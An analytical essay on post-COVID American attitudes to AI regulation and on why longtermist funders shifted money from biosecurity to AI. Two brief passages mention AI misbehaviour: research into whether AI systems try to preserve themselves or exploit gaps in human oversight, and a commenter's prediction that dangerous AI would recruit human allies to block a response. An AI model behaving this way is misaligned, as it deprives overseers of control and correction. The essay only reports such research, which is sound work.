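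Americans who trust science least are, if anything, more wary of AI, which gives little support to the idea that people who stopped trusting experts also ignore their warnings about AI. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025 and grouped them by how much authority they gave to science. In the group that gave it the least, 52.9% thought AI would be very or extremely risky for society, compared with 44.4% of the middle group and 48.4% of the group that gave it the most. Only 32% of the lowest group supported federal funding for AI research, compared with 62% of the highest. Some of this contrast is built into the measure, which includes confidence that science and technology benefit society.

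Trust in government may matter more than trust in science for support of AI regulation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), which used a 2023 survey of 1,099 American adults, found that people who trusted the government more were more likely to support regulation, while those who trusted AI companies more were less likely to. If the pandemic lowered trust in government, it could have reduced support for AI regulation. But confidence in business leaders also fell, which would have the opposite effect.

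The backlash could also have left people opposed to emergency powers of any kind. Some evidence suggests that conservatives are less keen on AI rules. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), right-wing respondents were less supportive of regulating AI systems that might have feelings, and more likely to want governments to do nothing. But conservatives were sceptical of regulation long before 2020, and AI feelings are an unusual topic in AI policy. Many of the state laws also gave more power to legislatures, which suggests that the objection was mainly to governors and health officials acting alone. An ordinary AI law passed by a legislature would not raise that objection, but giving a president the power to shut down a model might.

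A third possible route is party identity, since Republicans might oppose limits on AI because they associate precaution with Democrats. In the 2025 survey by Eom and colleagues, the parties were almost equally worried. By September 2026, there was a clear gap on a different question. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too quickly.

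| Question to US adults | Date | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least a fair amount of confidence in scientists | Published January 2026 | 90% | 65% | Pew Research Center |
| CDC's performance is excellent or good | 2024 | 65% | 19% | Adkins |
| CDC's performance is excellent or good | September 2026 | 20% | 32% | Adkins |
| AI will be very or extremely risky for society | October 2025 | 48.7% | 47.0% | Eom and colleagues |
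| AI is developing too quickly | September 2026 | 76% | 54% | Labow |

If COVID-19 had made Republicans dismissive of AI risk, the partisan gap should have appeared by 2025, when their confidence in scientists had been low for four years. President Trump, who opposes a slowdown, is a more likely cause of the later gap. Democrats may also have been expressing disapproval of him, just as their opinion of the CDC fell when his appointees took it over. But the two surveys asked different questions, so the gap on the pace of AI may already have existed in 2025.

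Even if the pandemic caused the entire gap between the parties, its effect on national opinion would be limited. Republicans make up about 45% of adults, so if they were as likely as Democrats to think AI is moving too fast, the national share holding that view would rise by about 10 points, from 64% to 74%. Majorities in both parties already hold it.

Finally, people may be tired of warnings, in which case concern about AI should fade as warnings accumulate. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* found that Americans viewed AI scientists more negatively than other scientists, mainly because they thought AI research was causing unintended consequences. These views did not improve significantly between 2024 and 2025, even as AI became more common in daily life. Young adults might have the most reason for fatigue, since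 many lost months of school or university to the restrictions. Yet in the survey by Eom and colleagues, 57% of people aged 18 to 25 considered AI very or extremely risky for society, the highest share of any age group. One year without a decline in concern cannot rule out fatigue later, especially if several prominent warnings turn out to be wrong.

### Why lockdowns are a poor guide to AI policy

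A lockdown restricts almost everybody. In 2020, people lost their jobs, missed funerals or had to teach their children at home. By contrast, most proposals for limiting advanced AI apply to a few companies that train the most capable models. Ordinary users might wait an extra year for a better chatbot, but few would notice the delay.

During the pandemic, health officials asked the government to restrict the public, whereas much of the public now wants the government to restrict AI developers. About 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll said that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes a science teacher in Utah who complained that the government was letting companies "do whatever they want". Anger at powerful people who ignore the harm to everyone else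 can easily turn against technology companies, and Pew Research Center finds that Americans trust business leaders about as little as they trust elected officials.

That distrust could still count against a slowdown, since several heads of AI companies have asked for one.

Popular support for precaution also covers more than preventing catastrophe. Americans in the poll were about as likely to want protection for workers as to want human control of AI. A truck driver in Minnesota told Ortutay and Sanders that his main worry was self-driving trucks taking his job. Politicians could satisfy many of these voters by regulating employment and data centres, without doing anything about the most dangerous systems.

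### Will AI become a party issue?

When Victoria Krakovna compared COVID-19 with a slow AI takeoff in 2020, a commenter replied that AI risk would become politicised under the current political system, and that dangerous AI systems would find human "allies" who would help block an effective response. The first prediction has come partly true. The president now disagrees with many of those calling for a slowdown, and the parties differ on the pace of AI. But both parties give similar priority to human control of AI, and 39% of adults trust neither party to handle it. Dror Walter, who led the Annenberg research, said in 2025 that AI had not been politicised in the United States, "at least not yet".

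This could change quickly. During the pandemic, Republicans' confidence in scientists started close to Democrats' but fell by 22 points in 20 months. A Democratic president who made AI restrictions a signature policy might provoke a similar split.

Writers have mostly used COVID-19 to argue for taking AI more seriously, as Krakovna and Nate Soares did. In February 2026 Matt Shumer, who runs an AI company, compared the public's calm about AI with its calm in February 2020, just before the pandemic changed daily life. The case against AI limits seems to rely much less on lockdowns than on economic growth and competition. Trump says he opposes a slowdown because it would give China an advantage.

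Some of the politicians who fought hardest against COVID-19 restrictions have also supported rules for AI. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, became nationally known for opposing lockdowns and mandates, and in December 2025 he proposed state protections against AI. Marjorie Taylor Greene, whom the House of Representatives repeatedly fined for refusing to wear a mask, objected in 2025 to a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Two politicians do not represent a movement, but they show that people can oppose COVID-19 restrictions and still support rules for AI. Both could present their positions as protecting ordinary people from a distant elite.

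### Rules that would reach the public

The backlash would be more relevant to AI rules that people experience directly. Governments might require identity checks for the most capable models, monitor conversations for signs of an attack, or ban people from running powerful models on their own computers. Opponents could describe these rules as surveillance or control in the name of safety, and voters who remember vaccine passports might agree.

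An emergency shutdown of widely used AI models would be the closest equivalent to a lockdown. Officials would have to act on incomplete evidence, and millions of people who did not cause the danger would lose something they use every day. If the shutdown worked, no disaster would follow, and many people would conclude that it had been unnecessary. The withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026 was a mild version, because customers could switch to other products. A shutdown of every major company's models would be much harder to sustain, increasingly so as hospitals and businesses come to depend on AI.

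Governments could reduce this risk by setting the terms of any restrictions in advance. Macedo and Lee's criticisms suggest some terms, such as publishing an estimate of the harm the restrictions would cause, admitting how uncertain the evidence is and giving critics a formal hearing. The new state laws suggest others, such as having a shutdown order expire after a few weeks unless the legislature renews it. That would address the complaint that officials ruled by decree, while still letting them act on the first day.

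Public health powers matter for AI risk too. If someone used AI to create a dangerous virus, officials would need to isolate patients, trace their contacts and perhaps close public places, because restricting the model afterwards would not stop the outbreak. In many states, officials now have less authority to take these measures than they had in 2020.

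## Why did AI overtake biosecurity among longtermist funders after 2020?

Longtermist money and attention moved towards AI after COVID-19, the largest pandemic in a century. AI was already ahead in several ways before the outbreak, and biosecurity never lost its main funder, so the shift is weak evidence that COVID-19 made funders think less of pandemics as a cause.

### Where AI already led

In 2019, effective altruists gave about $40 million to AI and about the same to biosecurity. 80,000 Hours estimated that 430 of the movement's most engaged members worked on AI and 96 on biosecurity, and guessed that a year of each person's work was worth $100,000. Counting both donations and labour, the movement put an estimated $83 million a year into AI and $51 million into biosecurity. The guess about labour could be wrong by a factor of ten, but AI comes out slightly ahead even at $10,000 a person.

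Biosecurity funding stayed level with AI funding only because of Open Philanthropy, which was almost the only large biosecurity donor within the movement. In December 2020, one person found that the Long-Term Future Fund had given about 19 times as much to AI as to biosecurity. The same person also looked at donations reported to Giving What We Can, a group that asks people to pledge part of their income to charity. Only two of the top 100 recipients were dedicated biosecurity organisations, and together they had received less than half a percent of the money.

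AI still trailed biosecurity only at Open Philanthropy, and the gap there was small. *Effective Altruism* (2021), a set of slides on the movement's research priorities, lists $12.8 million in probable research grants for biosecurity in 2020 and $10.9 million for AI.

By 2024, AI was clearly ahead. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* puts its 2024 commitments to technical AI safety research alone at roughly $50 million. In *Historical EA funding data 2025 update*, Jacco compared several years of Open Philanthropy's public grant records and found that funding for AI had grown while funding for other catastrophic risks had stayed about the same. Those records are incomplete and may leave out as much as half of Open Philanthropy's 2025 spending on such risks.

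One critic put Open Philanthropy's total biosecurity grants at more than $290 million, which fits the other figures. Open Philanthropy granted around $40 million a year from 2017 to 2019, or about $120 million in all. If it granted most of the remaining $170 million between 2020 and 2025, it averaged a little under $30 million a year, and including the missing records would raise that average. Biosecurity funding seems to have stayed roughly flat while AI funding grew.

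The gap is much wider at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn on grants. Its 2025 round was $34.92 million, according to the fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) classifies the 89 recipients by their work and attributes about 86% of the money to AI and 7.5% to biosecurity. Some recipients work in both fields, but even on the assumptions most favourable to biosecurity, AI received about ten times as much.

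Opinion within the movement changed later than funding did. In *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization*, AI ranked third among causes and biosecurity fifth. By late 2022, respondents were about as likely to rate biosecurity above AI as below it (Elsey and Moss, *EA Survey*). Two years later, Pedersen and Moss, in *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, found AI tied for first place with global health, while biosecurity had slipped. Few people had turned against biosecurity, though, since 47% still called it a near-top priority.

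| Measure | Date | AI | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective altruists' funding and labour | 2019 | $83 million | $51 million |
| Open Philanthropy's probable research grants | 2020 | $10.9 million | $12.8 million |
| Survey respondents who called it the top priority | 2024 | 35% | 15% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants | 2025 | About $29.4 million | About $2.6 million |

Career advice moved last. 80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but it kept researching other causes until 2025.

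### What each explanation predicts

People have offered at least seven explanations for the shift toward AI, and an eighth is that the movement was already planning it. These explanations would lead us to expect the shift at different times and among different funders.

| Explanation | When the shift should appear | Who should move |
|---|---|---|
| AI progress made AI more urgent | As AI improves, and fastest after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 | Anyone following AI, whatever they think about pandemics |
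| Leaders already wanted more AI work | Gradually, starting before 2020 | Organisations that ranked AI first before the pandemic |
| COVID-19 seemed to make pandemics less neglected | 2020 and 2021, while governments were promising money | Biosecurity donors, who should cut their grants |
| Pandemic policy was disappointing | From late 2021, as preparedness bills stalled | Funders of lobbying and policy research |
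| Extinction by disease came to look less likely | From 2023, when the forecasting tournament's results appeared | Funders who care mainly about extinction |
| FTX collapsed | From November 2022 | Groups in both fields that relied on its money |
| Biosecurity had too few people and projects, partly because of secrecy | Before and after the pandemic alike | New donors and open funds more than specialist grantmakers |
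| Biosecurity work moved into AI programmes | Once AI models became useful in biology | Funders with programmes in both fields |

### AI progress and an older preference

The best evidence is organisations' own explanations for changing course. In 2025, 80,000 Hours' *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* announced that new work would concentrate on helping the world handle artificial general intelligence (AGI). The main reason was that AGI might plausibly arrive by 2030, "much sooner than most of us would have predicted five years ago". 80,000 Hours also wanted to act before governments and companies had settled on laws and norms. The announcement did not mention COVID-19 or claim that pandemics had become less important.

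80,000 Hours said it would do little or no research into careers unrelated to AI and would set a higher bar for listing jobs outside AI. It acknowledged that this would leave other causes more neglected, and suggested that someone else start a careers service for biosecurity or nuclear security.

Open Philanthropy put more weight on what money could achieve. It wrote in 2025 that it had expanded its technical AI safety grants too slowly and was now catching up. It had struggled to hire senior staff, and the results of its earlier grants had been disappointing. Better language models made the research more promising, because researchers could test on real systems whether AI would try to preserve itself or exploit gaps in human oversight, and try out countermeasures. Open Philanthropy built a new team and invited proposals for at least $40 million of research.

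AI progress made AI risk look closer and gave donors more to fund. The new funding opportunities mattered because tractability had been one of biosecurity's advantages over AI in 2019.

Both organisations gave these reasons while they were making the change, so they are better evidence than explanations others gave later. The reasons could still be incomplete, since an organisation has little incentive to say it is following fashion or distancing itself from a scandal. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* also credits advances in AI for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's narrower focus, but that is an outside observer's impression, without a detailed breakdown for earlier years.

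AI led among small donors and workers before the pandemic, and AI progress can't explain that lead. The movement's leaders also preferred AI in 2019, so COVID-19 did not create this preference. In 2020 they wanted 28% of money and labour to go to AI, more than double the 13% that 80,000 Hours estimated it was getting. They wanted 9% to go to biosecurity, close to its estimated 8%.

If those leaders had simply carried out their plan, AI would have ended up with about three times as much as biosecurity, even without ChatGPT. Progress in AI probably explains why the shift sped up and why the gap in some places is now much wider than that.

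A growing commitment to longtermism does not explain the shift. Pedersen and Moss asked respondents whether the very long-term future is the most important consideration in doing good. Average agreement fell slightly between 2022 and 2024, while AI became more popular.

### Did COVID-19 put anyone off?

Support for biosecurity among effective altruists rose in 2020 and 2021, when it should have fallen if the pandemic had convinced them that governments would now take care of the problem. The share of survey respondents who chose biosecurity as the top cause went from 4% in 2019 to 6% in 2020. Elsey and Moss found a fairly large increase in its average rating between 2020 and 2022 and suggested that COVID-19 might have caused it, but they were cautious because ratings for several other causes rose too.

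Biosecurity's rating was highest in the survey of November and December 2022, nearly three years into the pandemic. FTX went bankrupt and OpenAI released ChatGPT during those two months. By the next survey, only the ratings for AI and animal welfare had risen.

The neglectedness explanation has another problem. A donor who left biosecurity in 2021 because governments were promising billions would have had good reason to return when the money did not arrive. In their statements, no funders describe leaving or returning for these reasons.

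Disappointment with pandemic policy fits the dates somewhat better, since the preparedness bills stalled shortly before biosecurity's rating began to fall. This explanation also fits the disappointment that Nate Soares and Toby Ord expressed.

But funders kept supporting AI policy despite disappointments there too. California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill, the 2023 Senate forums on AI led to no meaningful law the following year, and an organised lobby against AI safety rules appeared. Open Philanthropy described all of this as disappointing and kept funding AI policy. A funder that gave up on pandemics because of political disappointments should have given up on AI for the same reason.

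Lower estimates of extinction risk could have influenced a few longtermists. The forecasting tournament's results, published in 2023, included very low estimates of the risk of extinction by disease, and biosecurity's rating fell between the 2022 and 2024 surveys. But Andrew Snyder-Beattie did not wind down Coefficient Giving's biosecurity programme even after he came to think direct extinction was unlikely.

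The surveys suggest why such estimates might have had little effect. People who focus on the long-term future, or who are comfortable with long shots, give AI higher ratings. Elsey and Moss found that these beliefs were much less closely linked to support for biosecurity, and Pedersen and Moss found no strong link in 2024 either. Many of biosecurity's supporters may care about it because pandemics kill large numbers of people. If so, they had little reason to abandon it when extinction seemed less likely.

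Public attention to COVID-19 also faded, which may be the pandemic's clearest contribution to AI overtaking biosecurity. The disease was constantly in the news while biosecurity's rating was climbing, but it had largely left the news by 2024. Part of the rating's later fall could be a return to normal after an unusual peak. It is hard to say how much, because about 3,000 people answered the earlier survey and about 1,850 the later one, and they were not all the same people.

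Explanations written years later can also get the order of events wrong. Pedersen and Moss suggest that the war in Ukraine contributed to a 2020 peak in concern about several causes, but Russia's full-scale invasion began in February 2022.

### The loss of FTX

FTX's charitable fund began making large grants to both AI and biosecurity in early 2022. The money quickly changed the movement's mix of spending. *Historical EA funding data*, a 2022 tally, predicted that animal charities' share would fall to about 5%, the lowest since 2015, because of FTX and strong fundraising for global health. The fund closed when FTX collapsed that November.

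The collapse explains why, for example, the main American lobbying group for pandemic preparedness lost its chief backer. It is a weaker explanation for the shift from biosecurity to AI, because groups working on AI also lost money. A commenter on Jacco's figures calculated that longtermist grants fell by 13% between 2022 and 2024, while grants for animal welfare fell by 23% and those for global health by 9%. Jacco later added data from more funders, and the apparent decline in total funding disappeared.

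If donors had favoured AI because money was short, protecting their first choice and cutting the rest, biosecurity should have recovered its share as money returned. It does not seem to have done so in 2025. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion that year, an increase of more than 50%. In the same year, 80,000 Hours narrowed its focus to AI, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave biosecurity only a small share of its funding.

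Critics also suggest that some groups may have dropped the name "effective altruism" and presented themselves as AI safety groups because FTX's founder had been the movement's most famous donor. This would have made AI more visible even if people thought pandemics were just as dangerous as before. The timing fits, but critics proposed this explanation after the fact, and groups that rebranded for this reason would be unlikely to say so publicly.

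### People, projects and secrecy

In 2019, the movement spent about $430,000 on biosecurity per highly engaged member working on it, compared with about $93,000 on AI per such member working on AI. At the time, 80,000 Hours said that biosecurity had a lot of funding relative to people. An extra donor would therefore have found fewer new teams to support in biosecurity than in AI.

Secrecy about information hazards probably made recruitment to biosecurity harder, because newcomers and donors have less to read and must take more on trust. AI safety researchers can discuss most of their work openly, and their field has large training programmes. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) mentions one that has trained over 4,500 students and professionals and another that trains more than 100 researchers a year.

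Secrecy and the shortage of people help explain why biosecurity did not expand much even when it was most popular, but both came before COVID-19, so they do not explain why the gap widened when it did. AI safety also had trouble hiring, as Open Philanthropy found. Rapid AI progress then brought many more qualified researchers into AI safety, and nothing comparable seems to have happened in biosecurity.

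The shortage may be easing. In spring 2026, Coefficient Giving invited proposals for work on engineered biological threats and asked only for an initial form of up to 500 words. It said in the call that it did not know how much interest to expect. Many strong applications would suggest that earlier donors had overlooked projects they could have funded.

### Biosecurity inside AI programmes

Some of the growth in AI funding goes to work that used to count as biosecurity. In 2024, Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety team spent about $25 million on tests of what AI systems can do. Some of these tests measure whether a model could help someone launch a cyberattack or create a pandemic. Coefficient Giving also lists a test of biological risk among the successes of its AI grants.

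Coefficient Giving has even used evidence about pathogens to argue for giving to AI safety. When it appealed for more AI safety donors in October 2025, it cited AI models' results on virology tests and the forecast of a fivefold rise in epidemic risk, which later forecasts did not support. A donor persuaded by this argument might give to an AI programme to prevent a pandemic.

80,000 Hours similarly now judges possible projects by how much they would help AI go better, though it still plans to cover biosecurity where it overlaps with AI. By that standard, it might publish an article about stopping AI-assisted bioweapons but not one about ordinary laboratory accidents.

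This relabelling can explain only part of the gap. Not all of Open Philanthropy's $25 million for testing went to biological risk, and the team committed about the same amount to other AI research. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's figures already allow for organisations that work in both fields.

The overlap also benefits biosecurity. The 2026 call for proposals justified new biosecurity grants partly by warning that AI could make biological weapons easier to develop. That year, Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* announced that both programmes were expanding. The growth of AI work no longer seems to be limiting biosecurity work at the largest longtermist funder.

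### Critics of the shift

On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader called Rocky objected to 80,000 Hours' shift towards AI. If AI might transform the world within five years, Rocky argued, the world needs biosecurity experts to build strong defences now, whether or not they think of their work as related to AI. Rocky also wanted the AI work to go to a sister organisation, so that people who care about other causes could still get advice. Staff at 80,000 Hours replied that they agreed that biological and nuclear risks were important and had considered a separate website, but thought their existing site did not convey how urgent AI had become.

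Some effective altruists go further and claim that short AI timelines make most other work pointless, because a safe superintelligence would solve the remaining problems and an unsafe one would make them irrelevant. This is a weak argument against biosecurity, because a pandemic could strike before any such system exists, and AI may make some defences more valuable. For example, restricting the materials for biological weapons achieves little while hardly anyone knows how to use them. If AI supplies the knowledge, access to materials becomes the main obstacle for an attacker.

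*Why we're launching the Frontier Biodefense Fellowship* argues for biosecurity work on the grounds that AI may be increasing the risk from engineered pathogens, that layered defences are feasible but badly neglected, and that work in the next few years will be unusually valuable. It draws heavily on the thinking of Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team, so it is not independent support for that team's priorities.

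The usual reply is that AI only has to be the bigger problem to deserve more money, even if other work remains useful. That is correct, and it is closer to what 80,000 Hours argued. But donors also have to consider how much others already give. Coefficient Giving estimated that philanthropists spent about 20 times as much on climate change in 2023 ($9–15 billion) as on AI safety in 2024. That implies roughly $450–750 million for AI safety, compared with tens of millions in 2019. The estimate is rough and may use a broader definition of AI safety, but AI has clearly lost much of the neglectedness that once gave it a large lead over biosecurity.

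Other critics worry that the movement has stopped comparing causes. They think ambitious people see that the most respected organisations work on AI and copy them without asking whether working on AI is still the best use of their time. Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours answered that every organisation has to choose some intermediate goal on the way to doing good.

It is hard to tell how much of the shift to AI was fashion and how much was good judgement, because AI really was advancing quickly. One sign of good judgement would be a clear account of what would make an organisation change direction again. 80,000 Hours said in its announcement that it planned to work out what would make it do so, but it had not yet published a list.

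A critic on the other side, who calculated the $290 million total, argued that surveys of biologists are too small and too biased to show whether the field takes engineered pandemics seriously. If the field does not, Coefficient Giving may already be spending too much on biosecurity.

### How the explanations rank

Rapid AI progress best explains the shift. It is the only explanation that matches the timing, applies to every organisation that moved, and appears in their statements from the time. The leaders' older preference for AI is a close second, because it explains why AI was ahead before 2020 and why new money was likely to go to AI first. The shortage of biosecurity workers and projects ranks third because it cannot have started the shift, though it made it hard for biosecurity to keep up.

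Moving biosecurity work into AI programmes explains some of the gap between AI and biosecurity funding at Open Philanthropy, but very little of it elsewhere. FTX's collapse seriously harmed particular groups but did not clearly favour either cause. Disappointment with pandemic policy and lower estimates of extinction risk may have changed some people's minds, but there is no sign that they changed a major funder's priorities. The belief that COVID-19 had made pandemics less neglected is the weakest explanation, because support for biosecurity rose during the years when that belief was most plausible.

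COVID-19 can therefore explain only a small part of the shift. AI pulled ahead at Open Philanthropy mainly because its own funding grew, so the pandemic could have contributed there only by keeping biosecurity funding from growing too. COVID-19 probably explains little of the shift at smaller funders either. Even if it had halved the Survival and Flourishing Fund's biosecurity grants in 2025 and moved all of that money to AI, AI would still have received about five times as much as biosecurity without that effect. The only change that the surveys suggest COVID-19 caused was in biosecurity's favor, and it may have delayed AI's lead in the movement's opinion by a year or two.
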